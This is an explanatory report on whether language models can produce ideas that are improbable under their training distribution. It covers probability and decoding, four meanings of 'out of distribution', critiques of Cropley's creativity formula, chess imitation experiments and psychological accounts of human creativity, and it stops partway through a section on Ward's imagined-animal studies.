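# Can language models reason beyond their training distribution? How models and people reach unlikely ideas

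## What a training distribution is and what it means to leave it

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. To build one, developers collect a very large body of writing and adjust billions of internal numbers until the program predicts each next fragment well from the fragments before it. This statistical view of language dates back to Claude Shannon's work in the late 1940s and still underlies ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers regard the training examples as draws from a probability distribution over texts or tasks, which they call the *training distribution*.

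Many critics think this origin limits language models to probable continuations or recombinations of their training text, while people can reach ideas that their own experience makes unlikely. This report calls that view the *confinement claim*. Whether it is true depends a good deal on what "leaving the training distribution" means, and people use the phrase in at least four senses.

### From next tokens to whole texts

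The fragments are *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 entries or more. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. This gives every token a positive probability of coming next, and the probabilities add up to one.

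The probability of a whole text follows from the chain rule of probability:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". If a model assigns three successive tokens the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1, the probability of the whole sequence is their product, 0.01.

Products like this shrink very fast, even for predictable text. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) measured how predictable one model's written reasoning was to a smaller model, using perplexity, which is one divided by the geometric average probability per token. On one group of competition problems the perplexity was 1.24, so the typical token had a probability of about 81%, which makes the text very predictable. Yet a thousand tokens at that rate have a joint probability of roughly one in 10⁹³. A tiny probability for a whole text is therefore almost no evidence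 that the text is surprising.

The program writes text by using a separate procedure, the decoder, to pick tokens. The decoder may always take the most probable token or draw at random according to the probabilities. Before drawing, it adjusts the probabilities using a setting called *temperature* (T). It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.5, this means squaring each probability, so 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01. After rescaling, the probability of the most likely token has risen from 0.7 to about 0.91.

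| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 (unchanged) | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Many decoders also exclude the least probable tokens. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, and top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both methods set the probability of every other token to zero.

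The distribution a model has learned differs from the text it produces under a particular setting. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) attributes the idea that models produce "the average of the internet" to confusing the two. A model learns a whole conditional distribution, including rare patterns, and bland output usually reflects choices such as a low temperature or a cautious standard prompt.

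### Base models, post-training and priors

A model that has learned only to predict text is a *base model*. The public rarely uses one, because developers follow this first stage with *post-training*, in which they train the model further on example answers, human preferences or rewards for correct results. This changes which outputs the model is likely to produce. Post-training uses comparatively little data. For Olmo 3 7B, an open model, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) reports 5.93 trillion tokens of initial training, 150 billion in a middle stage and 45 billion in post-training, which is less than one per cent of the total.

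Its effects are still large, because it changes what the probabilities are for. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, give the example of a biased coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that continues reports of tosses, and was trained on faithful reports, should write "heads" 60% of the time. A model that has to guess the result of an unseen toss should always say "heads", since any other policy lowers its accuracy. Both models may have the same information about the coin. A chatbot's near-certainty about its next word may therefore reflect a policy of giving the best answer rather than how often people have written that word.

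Post-training can also narrow a model's range. In a preliminary experiment with Llama-3-8B, *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025) found that the base model's answers to open-ended requests were 3.15 times as diverse as the post-trained version's, while the post-trained version's answers scored 5.95 times as high on quality. The experiment covers only one small model, but it suggests that post-training, and not only next-token prediction, may make chatbots' answers dull.

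The term "base model" has also become a little imprecise. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a middle stage of base-model training whose 100 billion tokens include about 1.9 billion of synthetic reasoning data and 1.1 billion of synthetic instruction data. Such a model is no longer trained only on text that people wrote.

One more term comes from probability theory. A *prior* is what a reasoner treats as likely before seeing the evidence in the case at hand. Bayes' rule gives the way to update it, for a hypothesis h and evidence e:

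P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

A reader sees a smudged word that must be either "horse" or "Norse". "Horse" is far more common in this kind of book, so the prior is 98% to 2%. But the smudge looks more like "Norse": "Norse" would produce a smudge like this half the time, and "horse" only a tenth of the time. Multiplying gives 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 for "Norse" and 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.098 for "horse", so the probability of "Norse" rises from 2% to about 9%. The reader should still bet on "horse". A reader who always bets this way will usually be right, but will miss the unusual word whenever it appears. Researchers use "prior" in a similar sense for language models, to mean the probabilities that training has built in before anyone supplies a particular problem.

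### Four meanings of "outside the distribution"

The world's text was not drawn at random from a fixed population, which raises a difficulty before we get to any of the four. Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* that true data-generating distributions do not exist and that talk of them hides choices about which population one has in mind. In their lending example, only three people among millions of records share some very favourable profile, and two of them happened to default. Hardly anyone would conclude that the true probability of default for such people is two thirds. The problem is worse for text, because almost every long passage occurs only once, so there is no frequency behind the "true" probability of what follows it. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) notes that this is part of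 why "out of distribution" is less clear-cut for language than elsewhere in machine learning. The training distribution is a useful idealisation with no exact edge, so anyone who claims that a text lies outside it needs to specify which edge they mean.

Take one example through all four meanings: a correct proof of a new theorem, two pages long, in ordinary mathematical prose.

In the simplest sense, a text is outside the training distribution if it is *absent from the training set*. The proof qualifies, since nobody had written it before, but so do almost any two pages of new writing. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, give the example of a sentence about a pond full of Diet Coke in a Montreal park. It has probably never occurred in any sample of English, yet most people would call it far more probable than a string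 of scrambled words. They expect the chance of meeting a new sentence to stay above zero even in samples many orders of magnitude larger than all the text available for training. Models do sometimes reproduce passages word for word, especially famous ones, but as Lin points out, most of their output is not copied. Language models therefore routinely leave their training data in this sense, which tells us very little about whether they can reason beyond it.

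A second possibility is that the text is *improbable* under the model. As a string of tokens the proof is extremely improbable, but so is a dull proof, as the perplexity figures above show. The probability of the idea, added up over every wording that would express it, is more informative. Most lines of the proof may be routine given the lines before, except perhaps one, where the author introduces an auxiliary function that few people would have thought to try. The rest then follows easily. If the model's total probability of getting past that line is one in a million, the proof is improbable in a sense that matters.

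A model can also produce an unlikely output if it is sampled enough times. If one attempt succeeds with probability s, then n independent attempts include at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, which is the quantity behind the measure pass@k. If s is one in a million, a thousand attempts give a 0.1% chance of at least one success, and a million attempts give 63%. Someone still has to recognise the successful attempt.

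A model's probabilities for rare text can also be wrong. LeBrun and colleagues used one trained model as an artificial language, so that they could compute the true probability of every sentence, and then trained other models on samples from it. The new models systematically underestimated the probability of sentences from the language, especially rare ones, and overestimated the probability of ill-formed strings. More training data reduced the error but didn't remove it. These were GPT-2-generation models, much smaller than current ones, so we can't infer much about the size of the effect in today's systems. But the results do show that a sentence to which a model assigns a low probability may not be improbable in the language.

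A stricter meaning is that the text lies *outside the support*, which is the set of outputs to which a distribution gives a probability above zero. A text outside the support could never be sampled. A language model has almost no such texts, because softmax raises *e* to a finite power for each token, and the result is always positive. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so, as Wu and colleagues observe, every finite text that the generation rules permit has some probability. Training also discourages probabilities near zero, because the penalty for each observed token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) therefore describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and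 a thin, nearly even layer of probability over the whole vocabulary, which limits the penalty for unexpected tokens.

The new proof is thus inside the support. But random typing also has full support, so we can't infer from it either that a model is unable to write the proof or that it is good at finding proofs. Wu and colleagues therefore replace support with *empirical support*, the set of questions on which a model gives at least one verified correct answer within a fixed number of samples.

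The decoder can set a word's probability to exactly zero. Hewitt and colleagues report that GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96 after the words "My name", so top-p sampling with p at 0.95 discards every alternative, including "was". The person running the model can undo this by changing one setting.

In the last meaning, the task follows a different rule from those seen in training. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a survey of how researchers test language systems on unfamiliar data, defines this formally. In *covariate shift*, the inputs change but P(y | x), the rule linking an input x to the right output y, stays the same. In *label shift*, the inputs look the same but the rule changes. For example, the phrase "it doesn't run" is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. In *full shift*, both the inputs and the rule change.

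By this standard the proof is within the distribution. The theorem is new, but the rules that make its proof valid are the same as in the textbooks. Addition in base nine is a better example of leaving the distribution. In base nine, 27 + 62 is 100, so the habitual answer, 89, is wrong. Researchers create similar problems, called *changed-rule tasks*, by altering one convention of a familiar task.

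Even here, the boundary depends on how the input is described. According to the survey, adding a marker for the domain or task to the input can turn label shift into covariate shift. For example, if the prompt states that the numbers are in base nine, the correct answer to the full prompt has not changed, and the training text includes plenty of material about number bases. The model has to act on that statement even though the digits trigger its habit of working in base ten.

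### Which meaning the confinement claim needs

Serious versions of the claim that language models cannot reason beyond their training distribution concern ideas that are improbable under that distribution, or problems whose rules differ from those in the training data. Models do more than repeat passages from their training data, since any new paragraph they write is a counterexample.

In *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026) state the improbability version. They argue that next-token training favours frequent continuations, which makes stylistic innovation unlikely, or even impossible once the decoder cuts low-probability words. David Cropley's formula for the creativity of a word choice relies on the same reading. The argument that innovation becomes unlikely is a serious one. Truncation does rule out any single word the decoder cuts, but this does not carry over easily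 to whole works. A decoder that kept only two candidates at every step could still produce 2¹⁰⁰⁰ thousand-token texts, around 10³⁰¹, and a new style may well consist of words that are each unremarkable in context.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested the changed-rule version in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* by training small models from scratch on letter puzzles. One rule moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so that APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves every letter one position to the left, giving PPLEA. The models had to apply two rules in a row and write out the intermediate step. Their full written solution was right 100% of the time on the pairs of rules they had trained on, 0.01% of the time on a new pairing of familiar rules, and never when the test included a rule absent from training.

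Performance falls dramatically, but the training was also very narrow. In one of the hardest conditions, a model sees only the alphabet rule applied twice. The rule shifts each letter by 13 places, so applying it twice returns every letter to where it began, and the final answer in every training example is the same as the starting word. It is hard to see how this could prepare the model for anything else. When about 0.015% of the examples were of the unseen kind, the models generally picked it up quickly. The researchers also report that the performance of fine-tuned models with up to 14 billion parameters depended on the distance from the training data.

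They support the experiment with a theorem:

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks as the examples increase

Here B is the largest possible error on any one example, and Δ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the test distribution lies from the training distribution. The theorem is sound, but it only sets an upper limit on the test error and does not predict that the error will be large. Since the error can never exceed B anyway, the limit adds no information once Δ reaches one half, and the theorem then guarantees neither good nor bad performance.

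To show that a commercial model succeeds or fails outside its training distribution, researchers need to know what was in its training data, but companies seldom publish that. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* has a category, "assumed shift", for studies that assumed, without checking, that their training and test data differed, and it found numerous examples.

In *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, Franceschelli and Musolesi make the most ambitious form of the claim. They write that language models sample from within human language, and so can work between the examples they have seen or extend beyond them, but cannot "jump or break boundaries". They contrast this with human *abduction*, which is inferring a hypothesis that would explain a surprising fact, and in particular with cases where the scientist has to invent the explanatory law. "Within" cannot mean within the support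 here, since the support excludes nothing. If it means "among the probable outputs", their claim is again about improbability, and they allow an exception where fine-tuning has pushed a model away from the human pattern. That exception is large, because nearly every model in public use has gone through post-training. Their main concern, though, seems to be changing the rules of a field, as the inventor of a non-Euclidean geometry did. That requires coming up with the new rule, whereas in a changed-rule task such as base-nine addition the questioner supplies it.

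People and models both constantly produce sentences that nobody has produced before, so this ability doesn't distinguish them. To find a real difference, we would have to test both on the same kind of departure from what they have learned, comparing how often each reaches an idea that its own past makes improbable and how well each copes when a familiar rule no longer holds.

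## The argument that predicting probable text rules out originality

The argument behind the improbability version of the confinement claim is short:

1. Developers train language models to produce probable text.
2. Probable text is unoriginal, since a text is probable when people have often written something like it.
3. So what a language model produces is unoriginal. Pushing it towards improbable text makes the output more original, but also worse.

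*Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (2025), a paper about advertising, makes nearly this argument. It holds that likelihood training favours frequent patterns and suppresses rare ones, so even larger models settle on safe phrases. The title refers to Francis Galton's observation that very tall parents tend to have children closer to average height. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because heights in a population don't cluster more closely around the average with each generation. Parents of ordinary height also have some very tall children.

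AIhub's *Why AI can't take over creative writing* (2025) argues that a model picks each word because many texts used it in similar contexts, so generation amounts to "plagiarism, one word at a time". By that standard, nearly everyone who writes is a plagiarist. Also, the context in a long passage usually has no exact match in earlier text, so the choice of the next word depends mostly on how the model determines which contexts are similar.

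### Cropley's formula

David Cropley, a professor of engineering innovation at the University of South Australia, turned the argument into a calculation. He starts from the standard definition in creativity research, on which a creative product has to be both original and effective, meaning fit for its purpose. According to Dolan (2025), in *A mathematical ceiling limits generative AI to amateur-level creativity*, Cropley multiplies the two, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

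creativity = effectiveness × novelty

In a language model, he argues, the two pull against each other. After "The cat sat on the", the word "mat" is probable, so it fits, but everyone expects it. "Growling cloud" would surprise people and make no sense. Cropley therefore treats novelty as one minus effectiveness, and with E for effectiveness the formula becomes:

creativity = E × (1 − E)

A very safe word with E = 0.9 scores 0.09, and so does a wild one with E = 0.1. The best score is 0.25, at E = 0.5.

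Cropley then matches 0.25 to a level in the "Four C" model, which ranks creativity from private insights ("mini-c") to legendary achievements ("Big-C"). The abstract of the preprint, *The Cat Sat on the xxx?*, places the upper limit at the boundary between amateur ("little-c") and professional ("Pro-c") creativity. In a 2025 press release from the University of South Australia, Cropley says that a skilled writer can occasionally produce something truly original and effective, but that a language model "never will", and that better results would require a new architecture.

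The algebra is correct, but the ceiling comes entirely from the assumption that novelty equals one minus effectiveness. Even if novelty does fall as effectiveness rises, it need not fall in a straight line. Other simple curves, also running from 1 down to 0, give quite different ceilings:

| Assumed novelty | Effectiveness at the peak | Highest creativity |
|---|---|---|
| (1 − E)² | 0.33 | 0.15 |
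| 1 − E (Cropley) | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 1 − E² | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| √(1 − E²) | 0.71 | 0.50 |

This matters more because Cropley converts the 0.25 into a professional grade, and the grade changes with the curve. Dolan does list the straight line among the study's limitations, along with the assumption of greedy decoding (always taking the top word) or simple sampling.

A bigger problem with the comparison is that Cropley doesn't apply the trade-off to people, so a human can score 0.9 on both counts, for a creativity of 0.81. Yet he says he is assessing products, not the processes behind them. If so, the same sentence has to get the same score whoever wrote it. As the previous section explained, a model can in principle output any sentence, including one that would earn a human author 0.81. The mechanism might make such sentences rare in a model's output, but it can't limit how high they score.

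### What training rewards

The phrase "trained to produce probable text" confuses matching the frequencies in the training data with always choosing the most probable text. Training rewards a model for matching those frequencies, including those of odd and rare continuations.

Sampling from such a model doesn't yield the most probable text either. Take 100 tosses of the coin from the previous section, which lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, which is about ten million times as probable as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are so many sequences with roughly 60 heads that a faithful simulator will practically always print one of those instead of 100 heads.

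Low temperatures and post-training make output more commonplace. But their effects vary with the model and its settings, so they are weak evidence for a mathematical limit on originality.

### Rare texts made of ordinary words

A text made of predictable words soon becomes improbable as it gets longer, because the probabilities of its words multiply. A sentence of twenty words, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about one in a million.

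Cropley's formula doesn't work for a whole sentence like this one. If novelty is one minus probability and effectiveness is probability, the sentence is almost perfectly novel but almost completely ineffective. The product is about one in a million, and nearly every other sentence of that length would also score close to zero, whether it came from a novel or a parking notice. So the formula gives sensible values only for single words, and a text's originality rarely comes from single words. For example, "To be, or not to be, that is the question" contains no unusual words.

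The same goes for reasoning. If two twenty-digit numbers are picked at random, almost certainly nobody has ever written down their product, yet every digit of it follows from the times tables and carrying. Proving a new theorem is harder because the prover also has to choose which steps to take. If a proof takes 30 steps and a model gives each correct step a probability of 0.9 given the earlier ones, it will complete the proof in about 4% of attempts. At 0.5 per step, it will succeed about once in a billion attempts. The theorem is equally new in both cases, but the model's chance of proving it depends on how probable each correct step is given the earlier ones.

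Franceschelli and Musolesi accept that in many cases a product can be creative even though every step towards it was standard. This is especially true when it joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, which the philosopher Margaret Boden calls *combinational* creativity. They also credit GPT-5.2 with deriving a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a set of expressions and spotting the pattern behind them. They think *transformational* creativity, which changes the rules of a domain, is an exception because it needs individual steps that break a norm.

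### Probable text and good text

The claim that original output must be poor depends on equating effectiveness with probability. A good punch line is effective because it fits the joke, even though hardly anyone sees it coming. Probable sentences can also be false, as with the familiar "People use only ten per cent of their brains."

Higher probability doesn't always mean higher quality in ordinary prose either. *On the probability-quality paradox in language generation* (2022) compared the probability of texts with how highly people rated them. The best texts were mostly not the most probable ones. Their surprise, the negative logarithm of their probability, was close to the model's *entropy*, which is the average surprise of the text it generates. In the coin example, they correspond to the sequences with about 60 heads. *Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) applies the same idea to each word,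 favouring words about as informative as expected from the context. Neither result is about masterpieces, but both are evidence against the rule that a more probable word is always more effective.

Word probability is also a poor measure of novelty. Raising the temperature makes a model choose improbable words more often, but Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2024) found only a weak correlation between temperature and the novelty of stories, using one model and one fixed prompt.

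There seems to be some trade-off between novelty and appropriateness. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) had models list words in response to a cue word. It measured novelty by how far apart the listed words were in meaning, and appropriateness by how closely they related to the cue. The basic models had high novelty and the lowest appropriateness, while the more advanced ones balanced the two. Some models did better than others on both measures, though, so the trade-off isn't the same for every model. *Creative Priming* (2026) also uses separate measures, scoring a response's quality separately from its distance from a set of reference responses. Separate measures allow experiments to test how novelty and quality are related, whereas Cropley's formula fixes that relationship in advance.

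### Interpolation and extrapolation

In a geometric version of the argument, neural networks only *interpolate*, or fill in the gaps between their training examples, but originality requires *extrapolation*, or going beyond them.

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, took this literally. They treat each example as a point in space, with one dimension for every number needed to describe it, so a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in 784 dimensions. The *convex hull* of the data is the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the points. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A new point counts as interpolation if it falls inside the hull and as extrapolation if it falls outside.

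In high dimensions almost everything is outside. The paper cites a theorem about N points drawn evenly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to zero unless N exceeds roughly

2^(d/2) / d

For 100 dimensions, that comes to about 11 trillion examples. The researchers found the same pattern in real images. They took an image-recognition network that describes each picture with 512 numbers and picked some of those numbers at random. With 10 numbers, at least 90% of new images fell inside the hull of the training images. With 30, the share was 1% or less on two of the three collections they tested and about 14% on the third, a set of handwritten digits.

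So the claim that networks work only because they interpolate is false if interpolating means staying inside the hull. But even a new photograph of an ordinary cat will fall outside the hull, so the result doesn't show whether a model can handle cases unlike anything in its training. The tests also used images, not text. Balestriero and colleagues conclude that the hull is a bad guide to performance and call for better definitions.

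Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that they had used the wrong space. A ship halfway from London to New York is between the two cities in the ordinary sense, but it isn't on the straight line joining them, because that line runs through the Earth. Bonnasse-Gahot compressed the activity of 128 artificial neurons in small image classifiers and found that four to eight numbers preserved nearly all of the classifiers' accuracy. In that compressed space, the great majority of new images lay inside the hull of the training images.

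This reply also has a weakness, because with tens of thousands of training points in so few dimensions, the hull will contain nearly everything, for the same reason that it contains almost nothing in hundreds of dimensions. More usefully, Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being inside the hull did, especially in the better models. That supports the critics' intuition that performance depends on nearby examples, at least for small image classifiers.

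The hull also doesn't distinguish between two ways of leaving the data, which Ord (2024) separates in *Interpolation, Extrapolation, Hyperpolation*. If data points lie along a line on a sheet of paper, estimating a value further along the line is extrapolation. Estimating one off the line, in a direction in which the data never varied, is *hyperpolation*. Franceschelli and Musolesi use this term to restate their position that language models interpolate and extrapolate but do not yet hyperpolate, and that transformational creativity requires hyperpolation. People who say that a model trained on physics before Einstein could never have produced relativity seem to have something similar in mind. But there is no agreed list of the dimensions along which ideas vary, so it is hard to say when a text has added one. Franceschelli and Musolesi concede that testing for transformational creativity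 is an open and perhaps unsolvable problem, so there is little direct evidence for their claim that models do not yet hyperpolate.

Chess allows a cleaner test, because researchers can control what a model has seen. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network of 270 million parameters on over 500 million positions to predict the move that the chess program Stockfish judged best. Before training, they removed every position that can arise only when a pawn is promoted to another piece, such as one with three white queens. They then tested the model on kinds of positions it had never seen.

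| Test positions | Legal moves | Agrees with Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with unseen sets of pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with up to 15 white knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The model followed the rules of movement very well, even on absurd boards. It also played well on the unseen puzzles, but much worse on the strangest positions. A shuffled starting position offers many reasonable moves, so disagreeing with Stockfish there isn't strong evidence of bad play. That explanation is less convincing for the boards full of knights, where the model's move was among Stockfish's top ten only 13.8% of the time. Even for one model playing one game, whether it can extrapolate depends on the skill being tested and how strange the position is.

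### Beating the players it learned from

The remaining version of the argument is that a model trained to imitate people can only be as good as the average of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this by training models with 50 million parameters to predict the next character in records of online chess games. The models never saw a board or a list of rules. The researchers trained each model only on games by players below a certain rating, then measured its rating in games against Stockfish.

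At a temperature close to zero, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached ratings of around 1500, so each played better than every player it had learned from.

The explanation is a majority vote, which the best move can win because the players' blunders differ. Suppose that in some position 40% of players find the best move, while 10% choose each of six different blunders. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. Zhang and colleagues prove that at this setting, if every player contributes equally in every position, the imitator can't beat the best player, because its expected score is the players' average. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the best move's share to about 73%, and close to zero the model plays it almost every time.

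In the real games, most of the benefit came from a small number of positions. For the model trained on the weakest players, the lower temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions.

The vote fails when most players make the same mistake. If 55% make it and 45% avoid it, the low-temperature model makes it every time. The vote also needs players who differ from one another. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not surpass them, and the researchers found less variety in those players' moves. They suggest that random errors roughly account for the difference between a 1000-rated player and a 1500-rated player, but not for the difference between a 1500-rated player and a 2000-rated player.

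The experiment rebuts the claim that a model can be "only average", but it is weak evidence of originality, because the model improved by becoming more conventional. In a position that many players have faced, it beats them by choosing the move most of them would have chosen. Zhang and colleagues say they show that the model removes errors, and offer no evidence that it finds solutions a human expert could not devise.

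Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, looked for other ways an imitator can outdo its sources. They invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, and generated texts by simulated experts who each knew only some of them. Voting worked here too. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes, a model trained on their texts answered over 80% of questions correctly.

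When non-experts share a misconception, voting no longer helps. The model can still do well if people write mostly about what they know, because most texts on a topic then come from those who understand it. With enough such experts, the model got almost everything right, even when each expert knew as little as 1% of the facts.

The most relevant test for originality used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know who a person's mother is, and another where that woman was born. A model with a billion parameters combined such facts correctly 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it was correct over 60% of the time. This is a modest kind of combinational creativity, because the answers appeared in no source but followed from facts that did. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover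 the discovery of new skills.

### The argument that survives

A weaker argument gets past all these objections. It is about how often a model reaches a good idea:

1. Training a model only to predict text makes an idea roughly as probable, after a given prompt, as it is in the sources.
2. Some good ideas are rare in the sources, and no series of individually likely steps leads to them from the prompts that people write.
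3. So a model trained only in this way, and asked only a few times, will seldom produce those ideas.

Better imitation of the same text wouldn't help, because it would only reproduce the same frequencies more exactly. The argument is only as strong as its second premise. It doesn't apply to ideas that likely steps lead to, such as the 30-step proof in which each step has a probability of 0.9, and we can't tell from next-token prediction how many good ideas are of that kind.

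The argument also leaves out selection. In Live Science's *Will AI ever be more creative than humans?*, James Lei, who runs a legal-claims company, responded to Cropley by describing creativity as "generation plus selection against a purpose". Selection can greatly change the outcome even if the typical output stays dull. Lin describes an exhibition for which Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with an image model and showed about 20. Lin also cites a study of over four million artworks, in which the average novelty of AI-assisted artists' work fell, but the novelty of the best work rose among those who explored the possibilities successfully. A follow-up with 31,076 artists found that each AI-assisted work was less likely to be historically new, but the artists made so many more works that the total range of ideas still grew.

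## How people reach unlikely ideas and how their ideas compare with models'

A model trained only to imitate text will seldom produce good ideas that are rare in that text. People differ from it in this way only if they often produce ideas that are rare in what they have learned from. In most psychological accounts of how people reach unusual ideas, past experience plays a large part.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

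Margaret Boden sorted creative ideas into three kinds. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas, as in poetic images and scientific analogies. *Exploratory* creativity finds something nobody had noticed within an accepted style or set of rules, which Boden calls a conceptual space. Examples include a chemist making a new member of a known family of compounds and a jazz musician improvising on a standard.

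*Transformational* creativity changes the space itself. Boden's examples include Arnold Schoenberg, who gave up the home key that had organised Western music for centuries, and August Kekulé, who proposed that benzene's carbon atoms form a ring, at a time when chemists were used to thinking of chains.

Whether an idea explores a space or transforms it depends on how the space is described. Kekulé transformed the space of "chains of carbon atoms", but he explored a neglected part of the space of "ways of connecting carbon atoms". So when somebody says that models can explore but not transform, it helps to ask who defined the space, and whether they defined it before or after seeing the idea.

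Boden also separates ideas that are new to the person who has them from ideas that are new to everyone. Nearly all the experiments below are about the first kind, and they involve combination more than transformation.

### Remote associations and blind variation

In 1962 the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick described creative thinking as forming new and useful combinations of associated ideas, and held that the more remote the ideas are from each other, the more creative the process. He proposed that people differ in how steeply the strength of their associations falls off. Given the word "table", someone with a steep hierarchy thinks of "chair" at once and then very little else. Someone with a flat hierarchy associates it less strongly with "chair" and gets to "food", "leg" and "multiplication" more easily. A language model's temperature setting is similar in that it makes the top candidate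 more or less dominant without changing the order of the candidates.

Mednick based the Remote Associates Test on this idea. People taking it see three words and must find a fourth that links them. For "rat", "blue" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese". Each problem has one correct answer, so the test measures the ability to find an existing remote link rather than invent one. Evidence for the theory is mixed. In 2013, Mathias Benedek and Aljoscha Neubauer compared more and less creative people and found similar hierarchies in both groups. The more creative people reached uncommon associations by producing more associations overall.

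In 1960, Donald Campbell argued that creative thought works by *blind variation and selective retention*. The mind produces many candidate ideas, tests them against some criterion, and keeps the few that pass. "Blind" means that the thinker can't tell in advance which candidates will succeed, not that the candidates are random. Critics reply that experts guess much better than chance, and some prefer to call the process partly sighted.

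The arithmetic is the same as for repeated sampling from a model. Someone who tries one idea a day, each with a 1 in 500 chance of working, has about a 52% chance of at least one success within a year. On Campbell's view, a person can reach a very unlikely idea without a special ability to think of one, if they make enough attempts and can recognize the one that works. A language model that proposes many answers to a reliable checker fits this description fairly well.

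### The wrong note in Beethoven's Eighth

Neither account explains why a composer would keep an idea that looks like a mistake. Anthony Brandt's *Amplifying the Anomaly* (2024) offers an answer. The finale of Beethoven's Eighth Symphony opens with a skittish theme in F major. Just as the theme winds down, the orchestra plays a very loud C sharp, which is outside the key. Beethoven could have gone straight on to restate the theme, as was usual, or left the note as a single joke.

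He builds on it instead. When the theme returns, a loud jolt comes earlier in the phrase. Later, when the music is about to settle in the home key, it detours into D flat major, whose keynote is the wrong note under another name. At another return of the theme, the note sounds five times in a row and forces the music into the distant key of F sharp minor. By then the intrusion is part of what the movement is about. Brandt writes that without it and its consequences, the music would be perfectly acceptable but more routine.

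This is a counterexample to Cropley's formula, in which novelty falls as effectiveness rises. Working out the consequences of the odd note makes the movement less like any other and also makes the note fit better. The first step is improbable, but it makes many of the later steps much more probable. The proof with one unexpected auxiliary function followed the same pattern. A language model also conditions on all the preceding text, so choosing an anomaly and recognising that it is worth keeping seem harder than continuing from it.

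Brandt makes three claims about why language models don't do this:

- They are drawn to norms, because training favours high-probability continuations.
- They are short-sighted, because they choose one step at a time without a large-scale plan.
- They can't judge their own work, so they can't tell a promising oddity from a bad one.

For the first claim, Brandt asked ChatGPT-3.5 to imagine a football match between Greek and German philosophers, the subject of a Monty Python sketch in which nobody touches the ball. The model gave each player tactics to suit his philosophy. When Brandt later asked for the most absurd outcome possible, it answered that the players would forget the ball and the match would stop. He then established that the model knew the sketch, so the second answer doesn't show that it invented the idea. But the exchange does show that a model can contain an unusual idea and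 still give a conventional answer by default. The first claim still holds as a description of what models do by default, and the measurements of variety below support it.

The second claim is out of date. Current reasoning models write and revise plans and drafts before they answer. Even without a written plan, a model that chooses tokens one at a time may choose them with a later one in view. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports that when Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, candidate rhyme words were active internally before it began the second line.

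The third claim is now only partly true. Models routinely find and correct errors in their own mathematics and code, often with a checker's help. Brandt himself noted in 2024 that automated scores for creativity often matched those of human raters. But the evidence on models' taste in open-ended work is still poor.

Brandt's comparison is also uneven because it sets Beethoven and Schubert against a chatbot's first answer. The human examples have been selected for success, since people don't perform the symphonies in which an odd note led nowhere.

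### How far people depend on what they know

Ordinary people stay close to the familiar even when a task invites them to leave it. In experiments that Thomas Ward published in 1994, college students imagined and drew animals living on a planet elsewhere in the galaxy. Most of the creatures had matching left and right sides, sense organs such as eyes, and limbs such as legs, although the instructions didn't ask for these features. When Ward told students that the creature had feathers, they tended to add wings and a beak as well, since the three go together on Earth.

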